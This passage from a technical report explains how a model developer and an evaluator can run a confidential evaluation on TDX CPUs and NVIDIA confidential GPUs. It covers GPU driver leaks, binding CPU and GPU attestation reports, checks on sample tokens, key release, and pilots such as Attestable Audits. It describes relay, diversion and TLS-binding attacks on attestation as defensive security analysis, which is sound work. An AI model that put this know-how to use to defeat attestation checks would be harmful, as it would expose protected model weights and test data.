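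The evaluator should worry more about the integrity of the results. If the host could make the GPU skip or repeat an operation without causing an error, that might change an answer. The researchers did not show this, and a random disruption would be more likely to crash the program than to make a dangerous model look safe. To check for this, the evaluator can repeat a random sample of the questions and look for large differences in the answers. Small differences are normal because the model's arithmetic can vary slightly with the number of requests it handles at once.

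A forged erasure signal could leave old data in GPU memory. The host couldn't read the data directly, because they would still be inside the CPR and only one VM uses the GPU during the evaluation. Another program in the same VM might be able to read them. The GPU's firmware wipes the memory at the next reset, regardless of the driver's signal.

### Remedies and NVIDIA's response

The researchers recommend encrypting the queue metadata as well as the commands, and protecting the completion signals. For the timing leak, they suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays. NVIDIA would have to make these changes in its driver and firmware, because the developer and the evaluator can't.

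The researchers reported all of their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a reply or a fix for them. The researchers also describe one improvement in newer drivers, which have two keys used only for erasure. Older drivers signed erasure commands with a key also used for other kernel work. One of the new keys is for encryption but wasn't in use when the researchers looked, so NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the commands later. The new keys don't protect the completion signals.

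NVIDIA's release notes for a 2026 driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, describe a workaround for wrong timestamps in modes that use a bounce buffer. The workaround fixes how programs measure the duration of GPU work and doesn't address the leaks.

Until NVIDIA publishes more, the developer should ask NVIDIA in writing which of the findings apply to the exact driver and GPU in the agreed setup. The developer can reasonably go ahead if the answer shows that only activity metadata is exposed, but an unprotected transfer of weights would be a reason to stop.

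### What TDISP and IDE would change

Many of these weaknesses exist because the driver and the GPU have to exchange data through memory that the host can read. Two PCI Express (PCIe) standards would let the GPU access the VM's private memory directly. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins the VM's trust boundary, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

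The process relies on a trusted security manager on the CPU side and another inside the GPU. It works roughly like this:

1. The host assigns the GPU to the VM and starts attestation over SPDM.
2. The security manager on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and measurements against its policy.
3. It passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If the VM accepts, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory, and IDE encrypts the traffic between them.

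The weights would then go directly from private memory to the GPU, without software encrypting them into a bounce buffer. NVIDIA could also move the exposed queues and completion signals into private memory, where the host couldn't read or forge them. IDE would also hide them from a probe on the link. Timing could still leak, because the host can see when a link is busy even if it can't read the traffic.

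With direct access, a compromised GPU could reach the VM's private memory, including the evaluator's questions and the keys. The processor prevents this when a bounce buffer is used, by restricting the GPU to memory that the VM has marked as shared. Attesting the GPU before the VM accepts it would therefore matter even more with direct access.

Every part of the link has to support the standards. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them. The switch has to pass IDE traffic through. Intel's CPU support is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Both have to ensure only an accepted device reaches private memory, and they rely on the IOMMU, the hardware that checks each memory request from a device.

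| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for direct access | The VM's trusted computing base includes the GPU | The VM has established trust in the GPU |
| How the CPU controls access | The TDX module manages address translation and the IOMMU enforces it | The IOMMU keeps a secure table of devices and their security attributes |

TDX Connect also uses a bit in each encrypted PCIe packet to mark trusted traffic.

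According to the evidence available from 2026, these features weren't ready for the example machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper presents TDISP and IDE as an alternative for Blackwell in one passage but places them "in the future" in another. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, citing NVIDIA's notes for driver 590, reports that Hopper and Blackwell supported only bounce buffers. The workaround in driver 595 shows that NVIDIA still maintained the bounce-buffer modes after that, but it doesn't show whether NVIDIA had added an alternative.

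Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and its developers planned the rest for later releases. NVIDIA's confidential-container software is based on an older kernel. NVIDIA lists Ubuntu 25.10 with kernel 6.17 or later for Intel and AMD hosts.

### Telling which path is in use

The mode in the GPU's attestation report doesn't identify the path, so the evaluator has to combine the report with other evidence.

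| Evidence | What the evaluator can conclude | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode is on | The GPU has its firewalls active | Doesn't distinguish a bounce buffer from direct access |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Whether NVIDIA supports direct access with that combination | Relies on NVIDIA's documentation |
| Measurement of the VM's kernel | Whether the kernel contains the code for direct access | Support in the kernel doesn't mean that the VM uses it |
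| Check by agreed software in the VM | Whether the VM accepted the GPU for direct access | Only as reliable as the measured software |
| Statement from the host operator | Nothing | The operator could lie |

The evaluator can look up the versions in NVIDIA's matrix of supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential mode. With driver 590, data passes between the CPU and GPU through a bounce buffer. For a newer driver, the evaluator needs to check the release notes to see whether this is still true.

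Finding only ciphertext in the bounce buffer doesn't show that the GPU is fully protected, because developer-tools mode also encrypts the traffic. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe that mode's protections as off, which would be worse than only exposing performance counters. A GPU in this mode fails attestation in either case.

Once direct access is available, the agreed start-up program should check that the VM has accepted the GPU and that IDE is active on the link. On Intel, the program can record the result in RTMR3 before it requests the weights, so the developer sees it in the quote. If the image is set up for direct access but the host provides only a bounce buffer, the program should stop rather than silently fall back, because the two sides approved direct access.

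## Proving that the CPU and GPU reports describe one system

Suppose the host operator has two servers. The developer's confidential VM runs the agreed image on Server A, which has a genuine Intel processor, but the GPUs attached to the VM are software imitations. Server B has eight genuine GPUs in confidential mode. When the VM requests attestation reports from the imitations, the operator forwards the requests to Server B and returns the reports its GPUs sign. Every signature is valid, every nonce is fresh and every measurement matches. If the developer checks nothing else, it releases the key and the VM sends the weights to the imitations.

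According to the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's reports aren't tied to a particular VM, and researchers exploited this in a relay attack by borrowing a report from another GPU. They also had a stolen CPU signing key, which a later section covers.

The developer needs proof that the GPU that signed the report also holds the keys with which the VM encrypts the weights. Proof that the CPU and GPU share a server isn't enough. According to NVIDIA's release notes, driver 580 added support for several confidential VMs on one host, each with its own GPU, so the operator could borrow a report from another VM's GPU on the same server. Proof of a shared server isn't strictly necessary for secrecy either, because a genuine GPU in another room would protect the weights just as well if nothing else could decrypt them.

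### A shared nonce

The simplest way to link the reports is to put the same nonce in each one. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues) describes how Intel's attestation service does this. The service issues a nonce, Intel's client software passes it to the NVIDIA driver in the VM, and the driver includes it in its SPDM request to the GPU.

A matching nonce shows that each chip signed its report after the request, so the operator can't pair today's CPU quote with last week's GPU report. The nonce doesn't stop a relay, because an imitation GPU can pass it on to a genuine GPU.

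### A hash of the GPU reports in the CPU's quote

The VM can also collect the GPU reports first and put a hash of them in the CPU's report-data field, which has exactly enough room for a SHA-512 hash:

report data = SHA-512(nonce, VM's public key, GPU report 1, …, GPU report 8).

The developer recomputes the hash from the reports it received. If the operator replaced one on the way, the hash won't match the one in the quote. The two sides have to agree on the order and format of the inputs beforehand, or unaltered reports will fail the check too.

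A match proves that software in the VM supplied the hash of these eight reports, but not that the reports came from the VM's own GPUs. A malicious program in the VM could hash reports from eight other GPUs, so this method relies on the measurements of the VM's software to rule this out.

*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a draft standard from Microsoft and NVIDIA engineers, applies the same idea to a whole server. A security chip on the server signs its own measurements together with one nonce and a hash of each device's evidence. An untrusted program may gather the evidence because it can't forge a report. It can drop or mislabel one, but the verifier catches this by comparing the devices' identities with a trusted list of what the server should contain.

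That would help a data centre check its own inventory, but the draft doesn't solve the developer's problem. Sun and colleagues state that it doesn't prove which slot a device occupies or prevent a relay over the bus, and they leave attestation by tenants out of scope.

Asad and colleagues' C8s also includes GPU evidence in a combined report, which its verification service checks alongside the CPU's measurement. Combining reports this way links them only if the CPU's signature also covers the GPU evidence.

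### A measured verifier inside the VM

The agreed image can include a program that attests the GPUs from inside the VM. Because the CPU measures the image, the developer knows which program checked them and can inspect how it obtains the reports.

In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind. A kernel module, which the VM measures as it boots, calls the NVIDIA driver to attest the GPUs. The system then sends the VM and GPU reports to a key service that runs in its own TEE. If both pass, the service issues a signing key. The module hashes the AI application and signs the result, and the service releases the decryption keys only if that hash is also on the approved list.

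The last step addresses a threat inside the VM. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage containers, can normally open a command line inside a confidential VM. Their design gives the keys only to the approved application and turns off memory dumps. The image for an evaluation should also have no remote command line.

A measured verifier proves that agreed code checked whatever GPUs the driver presented. This proof depends on the driver being part of the measured image and having opened its encrypted session with a real GPU.

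### Tying the report to the encrypted session

An imitation GPU on Server A could open a session with its own key and forward only the request for an attestation report to a real GPU on Server B. The measured verifier would then receive a genuine report about the GPU on Server B, while the driver encrypted the weights for the imitation.

SPDM can prevent this. The GPU signs the key exchange with a certified key, and the driver can check the signature and trace the key's certificate to NVIDIA's root. An imitation GPU has no such key. Software in the VM can then confirm that the GPU that authenticated the session also signed the report. If the GPU uses different keys for the session and the report, the software can compare the device identity in their certificates.

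The developer needs this link most, but verification results don't show it. The draft by Kostal and colleagues, which defines a joint result for Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, has a field called `akpub` for the public key used to check the GPU's report, but no field for the key that authenticated the session. The agreed software therefore has to compare the two keys in the VM, where it has access to both.

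NVIDIA's kernel driver is open source, so the two sides can check how it handles the key exchange before they approve the image. They could also add a few lines that export the session's certificate, much as the IBM and Ohio State researchers added code to record the keys.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) solves a similar problem for two TEEs on one machine. Both TEEs derive the same machine-specific key, and one uses it to encrypt the nonce. If the operator relays the request to another machine, the key there is different and decryption fails. An Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU share no built-in secret, so they can't use this method directly, but the secret they establish through SPDM could serve the same purpose.

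### Device assignment with TDISP

TDISP would build the link into the hardware, because only a GPU that the VM had accepted could reach the VM's private memory. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a standard format for the device's evidence. The software in the VM still has to read that evidence and reject a bad GPU, so it must be measured with TDISP too.

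The developer can't use TDISP on a machine that supports only bounce buffers. For now, the choices are as follows.

| Link | What it proves | What the VM must do | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nonce | Every chip signed after the request | Pass on the nonce | Intel's attestation service |
| Hash in report data | The VM endorsed these exact reports | Collect them from its own GPUs | The two sides can build it; a draft exists for whole servers |
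| Measured verifier | Agreed code checked the GPUs that the driver presented | Measure the verifier and the driver | EnclaveX |
| Report tied to session | The GPU that signed also holds the session keys | Check the key exchange and compare identities | The two sides must confirm or add it |
| TDISP | Only the accepted GPU can reach private memory | Reject a GPU with bad evidence | Not in bounce-buffer modes |

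### Combining the methods in the example

The agreed image can use every method except TDISP:

1. A measured program receives a nonce and requests a report from each of the eight GPUs.
2. It verifies the reports and checks that each one comes from the GPU that authenticated the corresponding session.
3. It checks that there are eight different GPU identifiers and that they match the GPUs the driver is using.
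4. It hashes the nonce, the VM's public key and the eight reports, puts the result in the report-data field and requests a CPU quote.
5. The developer and the evaluator each check the VM's measurements, recompute the hash and verify the GPU reports themselves.

A relay fails at step 2 because the identity in the report doesn't match the one behind the session. If somebody swaps the reports after they leave the VM, the hash check at step 5 fails. The checks in steps 2 and 3 are useful only if the VM runs the expected software, so the developer and the evaluator should check the VM's measurements first.

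The developer and the evaluator can repeat these steps with separate nonces. They should also repeat them after any restart or change of GPU.

### Intel's composite token

Buying a ready-made service is less work. Intel Trust Authority returns a composite token, a signed file containing the CPU and GPU results. Intel checks the CPU quote itself and normally sends the GPU reports to NVIDIA's remote service. It then adds NVIDIA's result to the token and signs it.

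One request can cover up to eight GPUs, which fits the example. Intel lists the H100 and B200 as supported and warns that it hasn't verified other types. Anyone planning to use B300s should test them first.

Intel's signature prevents the operator from replacing the GPU result later, but it doesn't prove that the GPUs serve the VM. Intel's documentation describes the GPU as "local or remote" and requires only that the GPU and its driver be on the same server. The sample token has no field that links the GPUs to the VM. Its two GPU entries have the same nonce, while the CPU part has a placeholder, "aaaaa".

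The token has room for data that the VM supplies, such as the nonce and public key in the sample. The agreed program could add the hash of the GPU reports there, provided the CPU's report-data field covers it. The developer would still need the original reports to check the hash.

A token can be valid even if the machine is unacceptable. In Intel's sample, all the GPUs pass, but the CPU's patch status is OutOfDate and the token lists six security advisories. Intel's service reports these facts, but the developer's policy has to reject the machine.

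Intel publishes rules that customers can copy into a policy. One requires every GPU in the token to have a valid signature, and another requires a particular model and driver version. They don't require a particular number of GPUs, so a token with one good GPU would pass. The developer should add a rule that requires exactly eight GPUs, each with a different identifier. Intel also advises against using the nonce field in these policies, so the developer's own software should compare that field with the original nonce.

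The sample token is valid for five minutes. A short lifetime is useful because a token describes the machine only as it was when the service collected the evidence.

### The draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA engineers

If the developer and the evaluator use different verifiers, they could get results in different formats and interpret them differently. Kostal and colleagues want to prevent this with a common format for composite results. Each result has separate parts for the TDX processor, the guest operating system and each GPU, as well as an overall status and a public key that the developer can use to send secrets to the VM.

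The format is a proposal and could change again. The IETF's website listed the May 2026 version as an individual draft. The engineers replaced that version on 19 July with version 02, which expires on 20 January 2027.

Version 02 renames the guest fields, so azurevm_signingdisabled becomes tpm_signingdisabled. A rule that rejects a token if the old field is true would not find that field in a new token and might accept the token. Policies should require each field to exist and have an approved value.

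Under the draft, which covers machines in Microsoft Azure, the developer should release secrets only if the verifier has established that every part is trustworthy and linked to the others. The set of GPUs must also stay fixed, because the token can't reflect a GPU that the host attaches later.

### Reading the sample token

Kostal and colleagues include a sample token that is useful for practice. Several of its values are obvious placeholders, so its faults aren't evidence about any real machine.

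The token's overall status is "affirming", and ear_all_submods_bound, the field for links between the parts, is "true". A program that read only those two lines would release the weights, even though the rest of the token contains several reasons to refuse.

| In the sample | Why it matters | Rule to add |
|---|---|---|
| Issue date in October 2022, validity from December 2025 | The dates don't fit together, and the token lasts eight hours | Require a recent issue date and a lifetime of minutes |
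| Different nonces at the top level, in the guest part and in the GPU part | The token doesn't show that they belong to one request | Trace each nonce to the current request |
| CPU status OutOfDate, with two advisories | The machine lacks a security fix | Require UpToDate and a minimum patch date |
| CPU measurements without reference values | The verifier copies them from the quote | Compare them with the agreed image |
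| Guest code signing disabled | The guest can load unsigned programs | Require signing, or proof that dm-verity fixes every file |
| Virtual TPM registers 0 to 7 only | By convention, these cover firmware and boot settings | Require evidence for the kernel, command line and disk |
| Two different values for the same encryption key | The developer might encrypt a secret to the wrong key | Require one value, and check it against the signed evidence |
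| One GPU | The example needs eight | Require eight different identifiers |
| No reference values for the GPU's fuses and some firmware | Nobody has checked those measurements | Require an empty list of unmatched items |
| GPU model GH100 in one field and GB100 in others | One chip can't be both Hopper and Blackwell | Require the expected model throughout |
| GPU purpose "CC-Bounce-Buffer" | This is the right purpose for the example | Reject reports made for any other purpose |

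The model mismatch is easy to miss because one field contains R0gxMDA=, which is GH100 in an encoding called Base64.

The purpose field matters because a GPU can also produce evidence for the operator's own management system. That evidence may be genuine, but it doesn't show that the GPU is serving a confidential VM.

The token can be "affirming" despite these faults because the status reflects the verifier's policy. The CPU part lists the policy tdx-default-v1, which evidently allows an OutOfDate machine. Kostal and colleagues say they currently prefer an overall status that reflects the lowest among the parts. Here that would still be "affirming", because the verifier gave every part that status. The guest part also meets Microsoft's compliance baseline with code signing disabled.

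The GPU part distinguishes mismatched measurements, which differ from their reference values, from unmatched ones, which have no reference value. The sample has no mismatches, so a policy that checked only for mismatches would pass it. The two unmatched items are the chip's fuses, which control debugging and firmware revocation on the H100, and a group of firmware files. The developer shouldn't accept either without an explanation and a reference value from NVIDIA.

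Disabled code signing may be less serious if dm-verity protects the whole disk and the CPU's evidence covers its root hash, because the operator then can't add an unsigned program to the disk. The image must still prevent the VM from downloading programs and running them from memory.

### When the binding field is missing or unknown

The binding field is optional in the draft, and its value may be "true", "false" or "unknown". A token can therefore follow the format without establishing the link that the all-or-nothing approach requires. The developer and the evaluator should treat a missing field or "unknown" as a failure.

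They should also compare the exact text of the values. These are strings, and many programming languages treat any non-empty string as true, so a careless check would accept "false".

Even a result of "true" can mean different things, because Kostal and colleagues don't specify how a verifier must establish it. One verifier might compare the GPU's session key with its attestation key, while another might check only the nonces. The two sides should ask which checks their verifier runs, and keep the checks inside the VM unless the verifier's checks cover the encrypted session.

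### A model split across eight GPUs

The draft also assumes that each GPU does not share the secrets it receives, and it treats sharing confidential data over NVLink as disallowed. That suits a service that gives each VM one GPU, such as the one Alibaba Cloud describes, where a firewall stops other GPUs from directly accessing the memory of the VM's GPU. It would also suit eight small models running separately on eight GPUs.

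A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit this assumption, because its GPUs have to exchange intermediate results. A token could list all eight of the example machine's GPUs as bound and still not cover those exchanges.

Intel's service checks each of the eight GPUs, but it doesn't fill the gap because its GPU results have no field for the connections between them.

NVIDIA's verifier for Protected PCIe comes closest to proving that the CPU and GPU reports describe one system. According to NVIDIA, it attests the GPUs, then the switches, and then runs a topology check to confirm that the devices are connected as expected. It puts the GPUs into the READY state only after that check. The sample output in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows separate results for the preliminary checks, the attestation of each type of device, and the topology check.

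According to *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, the only other supported arrangement on Hopper puts every GPU in ordinary confidential mode, with one per VM. On a server in Protected PCIe mode, therefore, no other VM has a GPU that could supply a borrowed report, although the operator could still get one from another server.

None of these checks covers the CPU. The tool has to be part of the measured image, and the VM should put a hash of all twelve device reports in the CPU's quote. The tool can also load switch evidence from a file. The agreed image should turn this option off so that the check always uses evidence from the switches attached to the VM.

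Neither Intel's token nor the draft provides an equivalent check for eight Blackwell GPUs. The VM can't attest the switches in that configuration, so the developer has to rely on NVLink encryption and mainly needs to know which GPUs hold the keys. A signed list from NVIDIA's firmware could show this, but neither format has a field for one.

Until such a list exists, software in the VM can check that the driver is using exactly the eight attested GPUs and reports NVLink encryption as active, then record the result in RTMR3 before requesting the quote. The record proves only what the driver reported, so the developer still has to trust NVIDIA's driver and firmware to keep the link keys away from other GPUs.

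Blackwell is still the better choice when the host operator has physical access to the machine, because a topology check can't stop someone from attaching a probe to the links that Protected PCIe leaves unencrypted.

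## Releasing the weights and running the evaluation

Once the developer and the evaluator accept the combined evidence, they have to get two secrets into the confidential VM, run the test and take out a result that other people can check.

### From agreement to erasure

Before anyone starts the VM, the two sides agree on a policy. It lists the image's expected measurements, the minimum patch levels, the number and type of GPUs, the model's settings and the limits on what may leave the VM. They also exchange commitments, which are hashes that expose any later change to a file. The developer hashes the unencrypted weights. The evaluator hashes the test set together with a long random value:

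commitment = SHA-256(random value, test set).

Without the random value, the developer could guess the evaluator's questions, hash them, and check whether the result matched.

The developer and the evaluator each encrypt their file with their own key and send the ciphertext to the host's disks ahead of time. The host operator starts the VM, and the agreed program generates a key pair and puts the public key in the evidence. The developer and the evaluator each send a nonce and check the CPU quote and the eight GPU reports. They should then compare the VM public keys they received over a channel that the host operator doesn't control. If the keys differ, the two parties are talking to different VMs.

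The developer can now encrypt the weight key with the VM's public key and release the result, called a wrapped key. It should do this only once, because the host operator could otherwise start a second copy of the approved image, which would also pass attestation, and ask for the key again. The key service built by Schambach and colleagues guards against this by tying its policy to one VM's identifier.

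The agreed program decrypts the weights into private memory, hashes them and sends them to the GPUs. It has to hash the same copy it sends. If it hashed the file and then read it from disk again, a developer that also ran the host could swap in another correctly encrypted model between the two reads.

The program puts the weights' hash in a new quote. The evaluator compares the hash with the developer's commitment and releases the test-set key only if they match. Releasing both keys at once would work, but the evaluator might run the whole evaluation on the wrong model.

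After the test, the program requests a final quote that covers the result and its context:

report data = SHA-512(nonce, weights' hash, test-set commitment, settings, results).

The quote's own registers already identify the software. A reader who has these values can recompute the hash and check Intel's signature.

| Step | Who checks | Evidence | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the code, policy and commitments | Both sides | Hashes from two separate builds | The hashes differ |
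| Start the VM | Both sides, in the next step | Measurements taken during start-up | A register has the wrong value |
| Verify the composite result | Both sides, separately | CPU quote, eight GPU reports, nonces | Bad signature, old nonce, wrong measurement or missing GPU |
| Compare the VM's public keys | Both sides | The key covered by each side's quote | Two different keys |
| Release the weight key | Developer | All the evidence so far | The VM can't unwrap the key |
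| Decrypt and hash the weights | Evaluator | New quote with the weights' hash | Decryption error, or no match with the commitment |
| Release the test-set key | Evaluator, then developer | Hash of the decrypted test set and random value | No match with the commitment |
| Run the test | Both sides | Repeated attestation | A check fails or no report arrives |
| Sign the results | Both sides and later readers | Final quote | The recomputed hash differs |
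| Erase | Nobody directly | The agreed code and the hardware's design | Possibly not at all |

The last step, erasing the data, has the weakest evidence. Shutting down the VM destroys its memory keys and a GPU reset wipes the GPU's memory, but the VM is then gone and can't sign a statement that this happened. The encrypted files also stay on the host's disks, so each side should use a new file key for every run and destroy it when the run ends.

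### A working prototype on CPUs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a similar protocol built at the University of Cambridge. The protocol has three stages, each run in a fresh TEE.

An optional first stage prepares the model. The developer checks the TEE's attestation and sends the encrypted model. The TEE quantizes the model (stores its weights with fewer bits) and publishes an attestation linking the original's hash to that of the smaller version. In the second stage, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that neither the model's code nor the auditor's can tamper with the measurements. It releases a single combined score, with an attestation covering the hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes both in a transparency log, a public record of attestations.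 The third stage serves the audited model to users and concerns whether they get the same weights.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, with no GPU. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits to save memory. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), a summarization test and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic answers). They compared the TEE with two ordinary CPU machines and with an NVIDIA L40S GPU running the model at 16 bits.

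| | TEE, 4 cores | Ordinary VM, 4 cores | Ordinary VM, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype cost $5.80 to run in a TEE, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of GPU inference. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that compares an ordinary four-core VM with the GPU.

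Most of the slowdown comes from using CPUs. The TEE was only 10% slower than an ordinary VM with the same number of cores, although it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour. At these speeds, a test of one million tokens takes 6.3 days in the TEE and 83 minutes on the GPU.

An attestation of the preparation stage can prove that the 4-bit model was made from the 16-bit one, but an auditor still has to test whether the two behave alike. The 4-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% accuracy in three runs, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to random sampling of the model's output, and the gap between the models to precision and context size.

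Anyone who wants to use the protocol on the eight-GPU machine must extend it. Its published steps omit key replacement and protection against replayed messages. It uses evidence from only one TEE, so a GPU version must add the composite checks and hash a model split across eight GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that confidential GPUs would cut the overhead to about five times, but later GPU measurements show far less overhead. They also wrote that confidential GPUs couldn't yet work together in one VM, but now they can.

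Amazon makes Nitro and runs the cloud, so the prototype's users have to trust the host operator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so each reader can pick the attestation they trust. Repeating the audit makes the score more credible but puts the secrets at greater risk, because breaking any one of the TEEs is enough to leak them.

### Trials on confidential GPUs

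OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for joint work on private data, ran an early GPU trial in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The trial used a Microsoft Azure machine with AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. It put no real secrets at risk, because GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's test.

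The two organizations wrote and reviewed the code using mock versions of each other's files. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including only 71 seconds to move files and run the test. The researcher could see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The trial is useful evidence about how two organizations approve a joint computation, but it provides little evidence about protecting secrets that somebody wants to steal.

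A pilot in 2026 used real secrets. Google DeepMind announced it on August 27 in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and the paper *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Google loaded its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a Google Cloud VM with Intel TDX and one H100. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts about harmful content.

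In this pilot, Google owned the model, operated the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore had to trust the company they were testing, even though attestation should have made that unnecessary. They also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because rebuilding Gemini from open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of Google's guest operating system is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because the process uses private signing keys.

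Trask and colleagues disclose all of these limits. Their general account of the method describes fully reproducible software and no central verifier, which is better read as a goal than as a description of the pilot. The pilot is evidence that the procedure can work, but they published no scores, so it provides no evidence about Gemini's safety.

There is no public record of an evaluation like this on a frontier-scale model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on a single 80 GB GPU, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of confidential GPUs as their next milestone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

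Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) presents a design from a report with the security company Pattern Labs. The design is for serving customers, not for evaluations, and Anthropic calls it early research. A small "loader" runs in its own VM, decrypts data and passes it to the AI chip. A key server releases the keys only after checking the loader's boot measurements. The rest of the serving software handles only encrypted data, so engineers can change it without weakening the protection.

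An evaluation could use the same split, which would leave the developer and the evaluator with much less code to inspect. The rest of the design would suit them less well, because Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, since not all of its AI chips support confidential computing.

### Sending the key to the right machine

The developer's wrapped key crosses a network that the host operator controls. Most software protects such traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity with a certificate and the two ends agree on session keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client also learns what software the server runs.

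The client must check that the machine in the report is the one at the other end of the connection. Otherwise an attacker could relay a CPU quote just as they could relay a GPU report, as *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned.

A common defence is to put a hash of the server's public key in the report data. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) explains why this stops simple forwarding. If an attacker sends the client a genuine quote but uses its own key for the connection, that key doesn't match the hash. If the attacker only passes along the encrypted traffic, the connection still ends inside the approved VM, so the attacker can't read it.

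This defence doesn't stop a diversion attack, in which the client reaches a genuine VM on the wrong machine. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found this problem in designs that send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. The client then learns what the server runs but not which server it is. The developer could send the weight key to a genuine copy of the VM in a laboratory where someone is ready to attack the processor.

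The defence also fails if someone steals the VM's private key. For example, if a bug let the host operator copy the key, the operator could answer the developer's connection itself, pass the developer's nonce to the real VM and return the fresh quote. The nonce, measurements and public key in the quote would all be correct, and the operator could use the stolen key to read whatever the developer sends.

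In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways to tie the evidence to the connection during the handshake. They modelled each in ProVerif, which searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. Four methods used one value each: the client's TLS nonce, the client's attestation nonce, the server's public key, or an "early exporter", which both ends derive from the unfinished handshake. The other three combined the attestation nonce with the exporter, with the public key, or with both. All seven allowed relay attacks because none tied the evidence to the keys that protect data after the handshake.

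The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and it received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry's title, reproduced in an IETF (2026) draft, says the attack uses "extracted ephemeral TLS keys". An attacker must steal these keys first, so access to the network alone isn't enough to exploit the flaw.

Their paper is a working draft, not an IETF standard, and some of the additional vulnerabilities it counts are still under review. The main finding has stronger support, because the ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted the underlying study after peer review and several vendors published advisories. The company Privasys archived its affected code and switched to another method. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable. Meta updated its technical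 description, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), on October 20, so users should check the current version of either product.

To fix this, Sardar and colleagues recommend requesting the evidence only after the handshake finishes. They argue that the evidence must also depend on a secret that the two ends of the connection share. In a relay, the operator has one connection to the developer and another to the VM. These connections have different secrets, so the VM's evidence doesn't match the developer's connection.

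Other researchers propose different repairs. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses a hash of the server's public contribution to the key exchange, which changes with every connection. The VM's kernel confirms that the contribution came from a connection inside the VM. A stolen certificate key alone shouldn't defeat this, but the hash contains no shared secret, so it falls short of what Sardar and colleagues consider necessary. *TEE Anchor* (2026) relies on proof of which organization owns the machine, which helps against diversion if the developer trusts that organization.

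In the example, wrapping the key adds protection because whoever terminates the TLS connection receives it only as ciphertext, as long as the private key for unwrapping stays in the VM. The agreed program should generate that private key separately from the TLS key, use it for one run only and delete it once both file keys have arrived. Attestation after the handshake would protect the other messages too.

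### Which model the result describes

The final quote identifies the weights the developer committed to, but the developer could serve a different file to its customers. Attestable Audits addresses this in its third stage, where the serving TEE fetches the audit's attestation, hashes the weights the developer loads, and stops if the hash does not match the one in the attestation. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

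This works only if the developer also serves its customers from TEEs. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* asks researchers and companies for ways to verify that systems run exactly the approved weights, so the government evidently doesn't consider the problem solved.

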